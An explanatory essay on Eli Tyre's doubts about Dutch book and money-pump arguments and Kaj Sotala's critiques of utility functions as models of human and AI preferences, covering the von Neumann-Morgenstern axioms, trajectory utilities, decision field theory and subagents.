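# Eli Tyre and Kaj Sotala on Dutch book arguments and the utility-function abstraction

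## What is a Dutch book argument, and what did Eli Tyre question?

On 22 June 2021 Eli Tyre posted an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, with a title that begins *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments*. A Dutch book argument defends a rule of rational thought by showing that anyone who breaks it will accept bets or trades that are certain to lose money. People who write about AI risk have often used arguments of this kind to claim that any sufficiently capable agent, human or machine, will behave as if it had a utility function. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Tyre had taken that claim for granted for years, but in the essay he proposes that the utility function "might be a bad abstraction" for agents in general, including highly capable ones.

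Tyre calls the essay "half-baked", says it may be wrong, and hopes someone will explain why if it is. He says it offers intuitions, not knock-down arguments. He traces it to conversations with people who doubt that AI poses a serious risk at all, and he thanks the physicist David Deutsch, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, and Alex Zhu for discussions that led him to the idea. Tyre does not share their doubt about AI risk. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization where he is head of strategy, says he began working professionally on risks from advanced AI in 2015. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong author, has published related doubts but did not write this essay.

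### Preferences and utility

An agent prefers A to B if it ranks A as more desirable. If an agent can rank a finite list of options from worst to best, with ties allowed, we can number them so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers and tied options get the same number. These numbers are the simplest kind of utility function. They carry no information beyond the order, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 900.

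To choose under uncertainty, an agent needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because it has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another against how likely each is. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where this extra information comes from. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she has no preference between the two. Suppose this happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has a utility of (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

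That sum is an expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility. If the traveller is one, she will choose a certain trip to Bangkok (0.75) over an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam (0.5). She doesn't have to do any arithmetic or think in numbers, as long as her choices match the ones the calculation would give.

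### A Dutch book against beliefs

The older use of the argument concerns degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 called degrees of belief "coherent" if no one can exploit them in this way.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a person is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it will not. In a Dutch book argument, someone who is 60% sure of something should accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. So she buys a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket for 60 cents each, spending $1.20. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

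Neither purchase looks foolish alone, since by her own figures each ticket is worth exactly what she paid. But her two degrees of belief add up to 120%, and probability theory requires 100%. If they had added up to 80%, a bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her instead, paying 80 cents for a certain dollar. Any set of betting prices that breaks the axioms of probability allows a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, that prices that obey the axioms do not allow one, provided the kinds of bets on offer are restricted.

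The arithmetic is clearer than what it proves about rationality. The bettor can decline to bet. She may never meet a clever bookmaker, and a confused one might take the wrong side of both bets and give her a sure gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this reverse case a "Czech Book". For reasons like these, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the fault in incoherent beliefs cannot be that they will in fact cost money. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the 20-cent loss is a symptom of a mistake that is in the bettor's beliefs whether or not she bets.

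### A money pump against preferences

A money pump exploits an agent's preferences through a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money. Tyre had in mind a version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No set of scores can represent this preference cycle, because onion would have to score higher than itself.

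The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. He prefers pineapple, so he pays a penny to switch. Before the slice arrives, someone offers him onion instead for free, and he accepts because he prefers onion to pineapple. He then accepts a free swap from onion back to mushroom. He now has the slice he began with and one penny less. Nothing in his preferences stops him from going around again, and a hundred rounds would cost him a dollar. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by Grace, describes the same money pump with apples, pears and quinces, and with a small fee for every swap, which drains the money faster.

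Yudkowsky calls this "qualitatively bad behavior" because the diner could have done strictly better by keeping the first slice and the penny. In other words, the diner followed a dominated strategy. Any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would have saved the penny, so the argument doesn't favor a particular topping. The penny can also stand for the time the diner wasted on the swaps. For readers who wouldn't pay even a penny for a topping, Yudkowsky suggests a stronger preference, such as not having one's house burn down.

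Tyre questions the money pump argument, which he calls a "dutch book". He disputes Yudkowsky's verdict on the pizza trades and offers the counterexample of a diner who would gladly pay to be hungry again. He does not suggest in the essay that it is fine to pay $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar.

The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they can establish different things. As *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) points out, Dutch books in the strict sense constrain only beliefs. A person with perfectly coherent probabilities can still have a preference cycle. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a proposal for training AI models towards internal consistency, also keeps the two apart. It uses de Finetti's theorem to check a model's probabilities, and Afriat's theorem to check whether the model's choices from a range of budgets are consistent with maximizing some utility function. A model could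 pass both checks and still have terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A diner without a preference cycle has a ranking, and a ranking is still some way short of expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what else it takes. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

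- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when the same chance of some third thing, Z, dilutes both.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and loses to Y when the chance of X is small enough.

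An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The pizza eater's preferences violate transitivity.

Completeness requires an agent to either rank any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent may do neither, even if it has to choose something. For example, someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. The dollar would probably make no difference, in which case she has a gap in her preferences and the theorem does not apply to her.

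Independence has a famous counterexample in human behaviour, due to the economist Maurice Allais. In Yudkowsky's adaptation, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yet the later pair of gambles is just the earlier pair with a coin toss in front, where heads means getting nothing. Write u for utility and let u($0) = 0. The choice of the certain million requires

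u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m),

while the choice of the 45% chance requires

0.5 × u($1m) < 0.45 × u($5m).

Doubling both sides of the lower line makes it contradict the upper one, so no utility function fits both choices. Yudkowsky builds a money pump for this case too, in which the subject pays a penny before the toss to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million one. If the coin comes up tails and the game goes ahead, the subject pays another penny to switch back.

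The theorem establishes that preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, if and only if they can be represented in a certain way. It involves no bookmakers, trades or losses, and it gives no reason for anyone to meet the conditions. Money pumps are supposed to supply that reason, one axiom at a time, but they need further assumptions about which trades an agent will accept and what it knows in advance. Gustafsson (2022) uses this method to defend all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*. *There are no coherence theorems* notes that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, well short of a mathematical proof.

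### The chain Tyre had accepted

Together, these ideas form what the field calls a coherence argument, which holds that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will harm itself by its own standards, so a capable agent, including an advanced AI, will maximize it. Tyre describes his earlier view in similar terms. He knew that humans lack well-defined utility functions and attributed this to human irrationality. He thought that, to the extent anything acted like a rational agent, some utility function reflected its preferences, whether or not the agent stored one explicitly. When critics scoffed at the idea of an AI "blindly maximizing" something, he was inclined to scoff back.

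Applying the argument to AI takes an extra step, which AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He observes that if humans could spot a failure of coherence in a superintelligent agent, the agent could spot it too, so powerful agents should at least look coherent to us. Others went further and inferred that such agents would be goal-directed, which Shah disputes. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021), published three months before Tyre's piece, explains being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

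Tyre begins by pointing out that "coherence" is a technical term that also sounds like praise, and he asks what is so good about the property it names. The usual answer is that an incoherent agent will lose money to a money pump, but it is not obvious to him that this is bad.

Tyre accepts the mathematical step from coherence to a utility function. He agrees that one can always construct some utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, "however strange and gerrymandered", but questions why anyone would want to once the threat of the money pump no longer persuades them. He objects that the function may describe the agent poorly by emphasizing the wrong features.

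Tyre is also unsure about the well-known argument that even an AI built to settle for a good-enough result will come under pressure to become some kind of maximizer. He thinks most arguments of this sort presuppose the expected utility framework, and he no longer knows whether they hold without it. He guesses that straightforward maximizers will be rare among the advanced AI systems that humanity builds. But he writes that highly capable agents with alien preferences would still probably be catastrophic for human civilization, however those preferences are best described.

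## Is it a mistake to pay to return to where you started?

Tyre's counterexample to the pizza money pump is a hungry person who eats a really good meal and feels full. He then happily pays a fee to become hungry again at once, so that he can enjoy another. If we compare only the two states, his preferences are circular, because he pays to become full and then pays to become hungry again. If the meal costs $30 and the fee is $5, each round leaves him as hungry as before and $35 poorer.

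Tyre agrees that this is "technically a dutch booking". But he sees nothing bad in it by the person's own values, and he describes the supposed exploiter as offering "a useful and appreciated service". The $35 bought a dinner, which we miss if we compare only where the diner began and where he ended.

Tyre appeals to prospect theory to show that such behaviour isn't exotic. In this account of choice under risk, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, not as final states. If people get utility from changes, it is unsurprising that they sometimes pay to cycle between states. But Kahneman and Tversky were describing how people choose, not how they ought to, so the diner's defence has to come from the example itself, in which he knows what he is paying for and is glad to pay.

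### Is there a cycle at all?

One commenter on the essay thinks the cycle disappears if we consider why the diner values going from hungry to full. He values it because eating feels good, so his utility function should include that good feeling rather than hunger or fullness themselves. The commenter adds that a strategy is coherent if no cheaper one gives the same amount of good feeling, so the diner can still make mistakes. He wastes the $5 if his appetite will come back on its own in a few hours and he doesn't mind waiting.

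The pizza diner can try the same defence. Another commenter observes that paying to switch back and forth is a bad way to get cheap, tasty food, but may be reasonable if the diner enjoys the switching. Someone else on LessWrong imagines a customer who makes the waiter swap slices for hours as a game and considers the fun well worth a few dollars. Another customer might believe that the proper answer to "would you like to switch?" is always yes, whatever the pizzas. Neither customer has failed by his own standards, though both lose money in the same way as Yudkowsky's diner.

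Tyre anticipates this kind of reply. He grants that we can assign utilities to changes instead of states, but he thinks this "just passes the buck one level", since an agent might like to rotate between changes just as the diner rotates between states. We could then assign utilities to sequences of changes, and so on. The process stops when each outcome is a whole trajectory, a full sequence of states and actions over time. At that level nobody returns to his starting point, because going around once more makes a different trajectory. The money pump argument then applies to no one, including the diner in Yudkowsky's example.

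A reply to another LessWrong post, *a confusion about preference orderings*, accepts this consequence. It describes an agent that is content to cycle from A to B to C and back to A forever as one that likes a strange history of the world. Orthodox decision theory counts this agent as rational even if it pays for every cycle. The reply concedes that money pump arguments, which seem to treat preferences as about states at a single time, fail here without some further condition.

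### A utility function for any behaviour

Once trajectories can have utilities, we can write a utility function for any behaviour at all. Start with the agent's policy, the rule that says what it does in each situation. Let H be the set of every trajectory the policy could produce, allowing for whatever the environment might do. Then define

u(h) = 1 if the trajectory h is in H, and u(h) = 0 if it is not.

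An agent that follows the policy is certain to end up with a trajectory in H, so its expected utility is 1, and no other policy can do better. For the pizza diner, paying a penny to go from mushroom to pineapple to onion and back to mushroom has a utility of 1, while keeping his slice and his penny has a utility of 0, so he maximizes expected utility by paying. The same construction makes a rock an expected utility maximizer. Shah uses a version that scores single actions, giving 1 to whatever the policy would do after the history so far and 0 to anything else.

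We must know everything the agent would do before we can write down its utility function, so we cannot use the function to predict what the agent will do next. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right in his disagreement with Yudkowsky, although the issue is more complex than Shah made it out to be. Its author later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relies on, but still stood by its general argument.

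A commenter on Tyre's essay sees a dilemma for coherence arguments. If outcomes are states, modelling a sequence of decisions is "inherently a mess", as the meal example shows. Treating outcomes as trajectories avoids this problem, but then the arguments don't rule out any behaviour. The commenter no longer knows what people who defend coherence arguments on LessWrong are defending.

The same commenter prefers to talk about rewards, which are numbers an agent receives at each step and adds up over time. This approach is roughly midway between states and trajectories, and it accounts for both diners fairly well. Suppose eating food brings a reward and spending money takes a little away. Paying for a second appetite can then increase the total reward, while swapping an uneaten slice three times brings no reward and costs a penny.

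Another commenter objected that a reward is usually something the agent can observe, and preferred to define utility as a weighted sum of local values. For example, a utilitarian could slide a person-sized window over all of space and time, judge how well each person in it is doing, and add up the results. The first commenter answered that rewards could do this too if we drop the assumption that the agent observes them.

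But a coherent agent's values need not add up from small pieces, and it may find swapping rewarding in itself, in which case the pizza cycle is fine again. Any restriction strong enough to rule out the pizza diner's behavior has to come from some view of what agents are likely to care about. So does a restriction to simple utility functions.

Grace argues that an observer may be able to rationalize a sequence of behaviour as coherent when it isn't, because coherence arguments constrain an agent's behaviour and inner preferences in combination. By this standard, a diner who really just wants a slice and his penny is incoherent, even if we can fit a utility function to his behaviour afterwards. This seems right, but it means we can't tell from behaviour alone who is coherent. We also need to know what a preference is inside the agent.

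### Going around in circles while deciding

One commenter gives what is probably the strongest reply to the meal example. The commenter treats a preference as a fact about deliberation, so preferring B to A means switching from A to B while making up one's mind.

Suppose an agent with a preference cycle is deciding what to do, and its default is A. It notices B, prefers it to A, and makes B the default. Then it notices C, prefers it to B, and switches again. But it prefers A to C, so it goes back to A, repeats the same steps, and never reaches a decision. The commenter writes that "the true 'money' in the money pump is thinking time". The agent would do strictly better to count A, B and C as equally good and look for some D that beats all of them.

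Yudkowsky's diner more or less fits this description, since he changes his mind three times before any pizza arrives. Tyre's diner doesn't, because he wants to eat the food before he gets hungry again, not just think about it. His options are more like "one meal" and "two meals with a fee in between", and he can rank those without a cycle.

The commenter contrasts the man at dinner, who can endorse the whole cycle while he is in the middle of it, with serial monogamists, who may feel that each step is taking them toward something good but would at no point endorse the cycle as a whole. Whether someone endorses the whole cycle is a better test of whether it is harmful than whether they have less money at the end.

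The commenter also has more general reasons for defining preferences by an agent's thinking rather than its behaviour. Money pump stories usually need "a magical genie" who can swap any reality for any other for a fee. Some preferences also concern things that no one can trade, such as the commenter's example of a preference about whether a famous mathematical conjecture is true. To test that preference through behaviour, we would need something like a button that makes the conjecture true or false, and the agent might press it just because it enjoys pressing red buttons. If preferences are about thinking, the agent only has to compare the two possibilities in the abstract. The commenter admits that this constrains what an agent's thinking can look like, perhaps unnecessarily.

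The loop depends on an agent comparing options two at a time and repeatedly reopening comparisons it has already made. An agent's preferences between pairs needn't determine what it picks when it considers all three options together. It could stop after a minute, or refuse to go back to an option it has rejected. Either rule ends the loop without removing the cycle from the agent's preferences, though its choice may then depend on which option it thought of first. Even where the argument works, it only rules out cyclic preferences. It gives no reason to accept independence or completeness, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs both.

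### Would anyone run the pump?

Some commenters ask how much an agent loses through a cycle, rather than whether the cycle is a flaw. One points out that if someone can pump X dollars a day from an agent, that matters only when X is large, so it may be misleading to treat exploitability as a yes-or-no property. The commenter adds that the threat must also be real. An AI that controlled everything could have incoherent goals and avoid any situation in which they would hurt it.

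*Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) says much the same about people. It argues that deliberate money pumping is fairly rare because most of the agents we deal with are more or less trying to cooperate. It advises anyone who trades in the investment markets to drop intransitive preferences as they notice them, but doubts that anyone has made a convincing case that such preferences do much harm elsewhere.

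An agent with cyclic preferences can also protect itself by looking ahead, without changing those preferences. Suppose the pizza diner knows which three offers are coming, and that they will stop if he turns one down. He reasons backwards from the last one. If he has onion at that point, he will swap it for mushroom, which he prefers. Accepting onion at the middle offer would therefore leave him with mushroom, and he would rather have pineapple, so he will refuse. This makes the first offer worth accepting, because he pays a penny for pineapple, which he wants, and keeps it.

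*Money Pump with Foresight* constructs a different pump that foresight can't stop, but it works only if the exploiter is persistent. The paper then questions whether being exploitable necessarily proves that an agent is irrational. It also considers resolute agents, who choose a plan at the start, stick to it, and can't be exploited. Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump, but tries to rebut the appeals to both foresight and resolute choice.

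Repeated exploitation may be more plausible than it sounds. A LessWrong commenter notes that a victim who catches on and stops talking to one trader can still meet others, and that a group of smart agents could take his money over years. Another commenter describes a case without a trader, in which a creature with circular preferences about being close to apples, bananas and carrots finds all three in one room and walks between them forever. The walking seems a pure waste of energy unless the creature enjoys it.

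The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a neat answer to the objection that Dutch books against beliefs don't matter because exploiters are rare. He quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and asks why a merely possible loss should matter. He then imagines a second person who has the same incoherent degrees of belief as the first, but who cares only about the money from the transaction in front of her. If she is offered the wrong set of bets, she takes a sure loss that she could have avoided, despite trying to get as much money as possible. The fault must lie in her beliefs, which are the same as the first person's.

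This does not carry over to preferences. If we made the pizza diner care only about money, he would keep his penny, but we would have replaced the preferences we were supposed to be judging.

### Does an incoherent creature have a reason to change?

Another LessWrong post uses the same pizza trades to examine whether a creature with incoherent preferences has any reason, by its own standards, to become more coherent. Losing money for nothing is bad for a creature that already has a coherent utility function. But the pizza diner got a series of swaps he liked for his penny, so it is unclear why he should reform because of the lost penny and ignore the improvements.

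The post argues that a small incoherence can spread to many other preferences. Suppose a creature is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will trade one apple for $2, then the $2 for two apples at $1 each. It can likewise turn two apples into four, or go back down to one, without making a trade it minds, so it implicitly values one, two and four apples equally. If it values a loaf of bread at $2, the bread is worth both one apple and two apples, so the incoherence extends to bread too.

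The post compares this to logic, where everything follows from a contradiction. A creature that can value anything at any amount can conclude that it would be better off more coherent or, just as well, the opposite.

The post's author is not sure that incoherence always spreads this far, and notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything. A gap in the argument may explain why. Getting from "one apple is worth $2, and $2 is worth two apples" to "one apple is worth two apples" requires the creature's indifference to be transitive, and we can't assume that of an incoherent creature. If offered a direct choice between one apple and two, it would presumably take two.

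A commenter on that post makes the same sort of point with a more lifelike cycle, loosely based on an example of Kahneman's. You have won a prize and can choose from:

- A: five lovely plates
- B: five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- C: five OK plates

Someone who sees only A and B might choose B because it has more stuff. She might choose C over B because its average quality is higher, and A over C for the same reason. No one has run this exact experiment, but the commenter finds the cycle plausible because people can't hold a whole future in mind and each comparison draws their attention to something different.

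If each switch costs her 25 cents, the commenter expects her to notice the problem quickly, because she will also compare her position with the one three steps earlier. She has the same plates but 75 cents less, and she prefers having more money, other things equal. In time she will learn to notice when two of her preferences conflict, because resolving the conflict lets her satisfy all her preferences better. The commenter restricts this to preferences about future states, so someone who enjoys the switching itself has nothing to fix.

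This is a good answer for a mostly coherent creature, because its orderly preferences give it a reason to repair the disorderly ones, but it offers much less to a thoroughly incoherent one. Such a creature might still change for reasons other than its own incentives. Grace also lists the incentives of whatever process produces the creature, such as a designer or a selection procedure, and the advantages that coherent agents may have over others. Endless oscillation can drive a creature extinct even if the creature sees nothing wrong with it. But evolution may not always favour coherence. The commenter who proposed the deliberation reading suspects that incoherent preferences are sometimes the best available way to get an organism to do what keeps it fit.

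### Preferences as directions

In a comment under his own essay, Tyre offers some "half-baked thoughts" about what could replace utility functions. He suggests that preferences might be less like rankings of worlds and more like gradients. In each situation, an agent would like to move in some directions and avoid others, and these can change as it moves. An agent may want to go from A to B, then from B to C, and then from C back to A. Asking what the agent wants then makes sense only relative to where it is. Tyre thinks this may be an advantage because it could resolve some puzzles about values.

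"Gradient" is a loose word for this. In mathematics, a gradient points uphill on some landscape, so a path that follows it can never return to its starting point. A utility function would be that landscape, with utility as the height. If an agent's preferred directions lead around in a circle, no utility function fits them, so the proposal keeps the directions without assuming a utility function.

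A commenter objects that the idea is "too expressive", which was also the problem with utilities over trajectories. For any policy, we can draw an arrow in each state toward whatever the policy does there and away from everything else. Every policy therefore has gradients, so we can't infer anything about how an agent will behave from the fact that it has them.

Another commenter likes the proposal but would also require an agent to want now whatever it can predict it will want in the future, a constraint Tyre had explicitly left out. The commenter argues that an agent that foresees an unwelcome change in its preferences will usually try to modify itself to prevent the change, or at least to alter how its preferences change. If the change happens anyway, the agent will look back and think its earlier self was wrong to resist. An agent that learns from such episodes will get better at predicting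 its future values and come to agree with the predictions.

The meal passes this test easily because, before he eats, the hungry man already wants to be hungry again afterwards. A person who expects a pill to give him a craving he now finds repugnant fails the test, but he can refuse the pill instead of adopting the craving in advance.

The commenter compares the result to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from them. For preferences, the equivalent guarantee would be that no one with cognitive powers like the agent's own could satisfy its future values better than it does. This guarantee is closer than the lost penny to what Tyre was asking for, because it measures failure by what the agent itself will care about. It won't persuade an agent that doesn't care what it will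 want later, and someone in the discussion under the essay asks why anyone would want the guarantee at all.

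## What has Kaj Sotala said about utility functions?

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010), written eleven years before Tyre's essay, Sotala questioned LessWrong's habit of talking as if individual people had utility functions. He granted that some "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model anyone's preferences. But infinitely many other methods could too, so he asked which model is most useful and which has the fewest hidden assumptions that will lead our intuitions astray.

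Sotala quotes three complaints that the philosopher Tim van Gelder made in 1995 about explaining human choices through expected utilities. The first is that such theories don't explain the motivations that give an outcome its utility. The second is that they treat utilities as fixed, so they can't account for how and why preferences change. The third is that they offer no serious account of deliberation, with its wavering and distress, or of how the time people spend deliberating relates to what they choose. Van Gelder thought nearly all the modified theories that relax some of the classical assumptions had the same faults, and he noted that all three concern time.

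### Decision field theory

As an alternative, Sotala suggests decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend set out in 1993. He had come across it only two days earlier and doesn't vouch for it. The theory begins with an ordinary expected utility calculation and adds features of human deliberation one at a time.

His example is a choice between two gambles, A and B, whose payoffs depend on which of two events happens:

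| | First event | Second event |
|---|---|---|
| A | +200 | −200 |
| B | −500 | +500 |

In classical theory, each event has a fixed probability. If the first has a probability of 0.6, A is worth (0.6 × 200) − (0.4 × 200) = 40, while B is worth (0.6 × −500) + (0.4 × 500) = −100. An expected utility maximizer picks A every time.

In decision field theory, the weights reflect how much attention the person is paying to each event, and her attention shifts. When she gives the first event a weight of 0.6, A is worth 40 and B is worth −100, so she favours A. A moment later she pays more attention to the second event, and the first event's weight drops to 0.4. Now A is worth −40 and B is worth 100, so she favours B. The payoffs are the same and she has learned nothing new, but anyone who watched her choose at both moments would think she had changed her mind.

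People don't usually act on their first thought. In the theory, they add up these momentary comparisons until one option's lead reaches a threshold. In this example, each moment adds 140 to the lead of one gamble or the other. If she attends to the first event in 60% of moments, independently each time, then with a threshold of 140 she decides on her first thought and picks A 60% of the time. With a threshold of 420, she picks A about 77% of the time, but needs about eight moments on average to decide. People have a high threshold for important decisions and a low one for trivial ones, which is why they agonize over some choices and not others.

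Later stages also account for past experience, which can give one option a head start, so a hurried person tends to stick with the status quo. Early or late thoughts can count for more than the rest. Consequences weigh more heavily as the moment of commitment approaches, and punishments gain weight faster than rewards. This could explain why someone eagerly agrees to give a speech in three months but dreads it the night before.

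Each stage includes the previous one as a special case, so classical expected utility is the case where attention never wavers and none of the other complications apply. Sotala accepts that we could see the complications as side effects of limited computing power, and that "the utility function of humanity" might mean whatever we would decide without those limits. But he doubts that this is the most helpful way to think about people as they are now.

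Decision field theory answers van Gelder's complaint about deliberation well, but it barely addresses the other two. It doesn't explain why an outcome is worth 200 or −500 to someone, and it keeps those numbers fixed. Sotala himself points out the second problem, and suspects that a better theory might look very different from classical decision theory.

### Is a simple utility function good enough?

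In the comments on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a user called mattnewport objected that microeconomics already predicts behaviour quite well with a very simple model of rational choice. mattnewport argued that a more complicated theory should have to predict better, and doubted that artificial lab tests of decision field theory were enough to show that it did. Examples of successful predictions included falling demand when prices rise and housing shortages under rent control. Another commenter replied that these were not predictions about how a person decides. That seems fair, since people may buy less of something at a higher price simply because they can't afford as much.

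Sotala conceded that utility functions can be a useful model of people in some situations and that he should have said so in the post, but he objected to using them indiscriminately. A commenter asked whether he was questioning them as a model of human behaviour or of human values. He said he mainly meant values, though he was also suspicious of them as a model of behaviour. The success of economics therefore doesn't fully answer his objection, because a model can predict how much petrol people will buy next month without revealing much about what they value.

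Another user, timtyler, argued that utility functions can represent any computable agent, using the same 0-or-1 construction that makes a rock an expected utility maximizer. Sotala answered that describing an agent this way adds no useful information, and asked for a case where it helps. timtyler proposed using it to apply general theorems, to compare humans with machines, and to clarify one's own goals. Sotala replied that other writing about motivation had given him powerful insights into his goals, and that translating them into utility functions would be pointless.

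Sotala has the stronger argument in this exchange. If we construct two utility functions by copying two agents' behaviour, we learn nothing from comparing the functions that we couldn't learn from comparing the behaviour. We also can't learn much about any agent from a theorem that applies to every agent we can rewrite in this way. timtyler reported that thinking of oneself as a utility maximizer was enlightening. That may well be true, but the utility function involved was presumably simpler than the one in the construction.

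### What preferences leave out

Sotala returned to human values in his work on value learning, the problem of building an AI that learns what people value and acts accordingly. An earlier proposal had the AI consider many possible utility functions and choose the action with the highest expected value averaged across them. In *Desiderata for a model of human values*, Sotala (2015) calls this a reasonable starting point but objects that it gives neither us nor the AI any criteria for judging whether a utility function is correct.

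He made a fuller case the next year in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), as a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), he presented it at a workshop on AI, ethics and society. Sotala writes that the best-known problem with utility functions as a model of value is that people violate the axioms, but that this is far from the most serious one. He is more worried that the standard concept of preference is a black box that takes in the state of the agent and the world and outputs a choice. Economists find this convenient because they can model choices without knowing the reasons for them, but an AI trying to learn our values needs the reasons.

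One of Sotala's examples is a psychological test called "Less Is More". A child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets the treats from whichever tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. If we inferred preferences from choices alone, we would conclude that these children prefer fewer treats, but Sotala presumes that they would disagree.

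Drug addicts may want a drug and also want not to want it. Brain researchers distinguish "wanting" something from "liking" it, and some interventions suppress one without the other. Sotala's intuition is that things we both want and like should count for more than things we only want, but a record of choices doesn't show which are which.

A black box also can't extend old values to new circumstances. American law traditionally gave landowners control over the space above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946, noting that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. An AI given only the information that people preferred unlimited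 ownership upwards could not have worked out that the change was acceptable.

Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that cover situations in which we have previously received rewards, and that we come to value these concepts for their own sake. He thinks the brain may record how good or bad these situations are partly through the feelings attached to the concepts. For example, someone who is afraid of snakes may start to avoid zoos, then situations in which a friend might invite him to one. This resembles reinforcement learning, a way of training AI in which a program learns to assign a value to each state based on the rewards expected to follow.

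Sotala still attaches numbers to states of the world, and he expects the AI to use its map of someone's values to rank outcomes. Unlike in the classical picture, these numbers depend on context and change with experience, and the resulting rankings are not guaranteed to be consistent. He quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's example of a person who feels that abortion is wrong when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. Her judgment shifts with her attention, much as preferences do in decision field theory.

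The AI could try to predict how she would resolve the conflict on reflection. But Sotala notes that the answer may depend on the order in which she considers her dilemmas, because rejecting an intuition in one dilemma could weaken it enough to change her decision in the next. If so, there may be no single set of final values for the AI to discover. He suggests that the AI might then nudge her toward values that are easier to satisfy, provided that she would approve of this under her existing values.

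The paper acknowledges that the framework is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. Sotala thinks a full explanation requires separate mental modules, some pursuing short-term rewards and others long-term ones.

### A mind made of subagents

By 2019 Sotala was developing this idea in a series of posts about subagents, which he describes as independently acting parts of a mind that may each have their own goals and beliefs. They could be sets of beliefs that the same system consults one at a time, rather than anything like little people.

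It is not obvious how a mind like this could behave coherently. Suppose one subagent ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, so their collective preferences form a cycle even though each subagent's ranking is consistent.

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala (2019) tries to explain how most people still manage to look after themselves. He defines coherence roughly as switching to a better strategy for achieving your goals once you become aware of one. This is a looser requirement than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Tyre's diner meets it if he knows of no better way to enjoy a second dinner. But Sotala also writes that bad things are likely to happen to an agent that isn't coherent in this sense, so he accepts a modest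 coherence argument.

People often behave incoherently only because they haven't noticed. If someone tells Sotala he could save time by doing his chores in a different order, he will probably just say "oh" and change the order. He is more interested in cases where people know they are behaving badly and carry on.

His explanation draws on a model of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in selecting actions. Different brain systems send competing bids for actions, and a strong bid suppresses the others until one action wins. In his example, you are eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park when two velociraptors charge in. The winning bid had been "let's keep eating", from your hunger, but now your threat system makes a much stronger bid for "let's run away".

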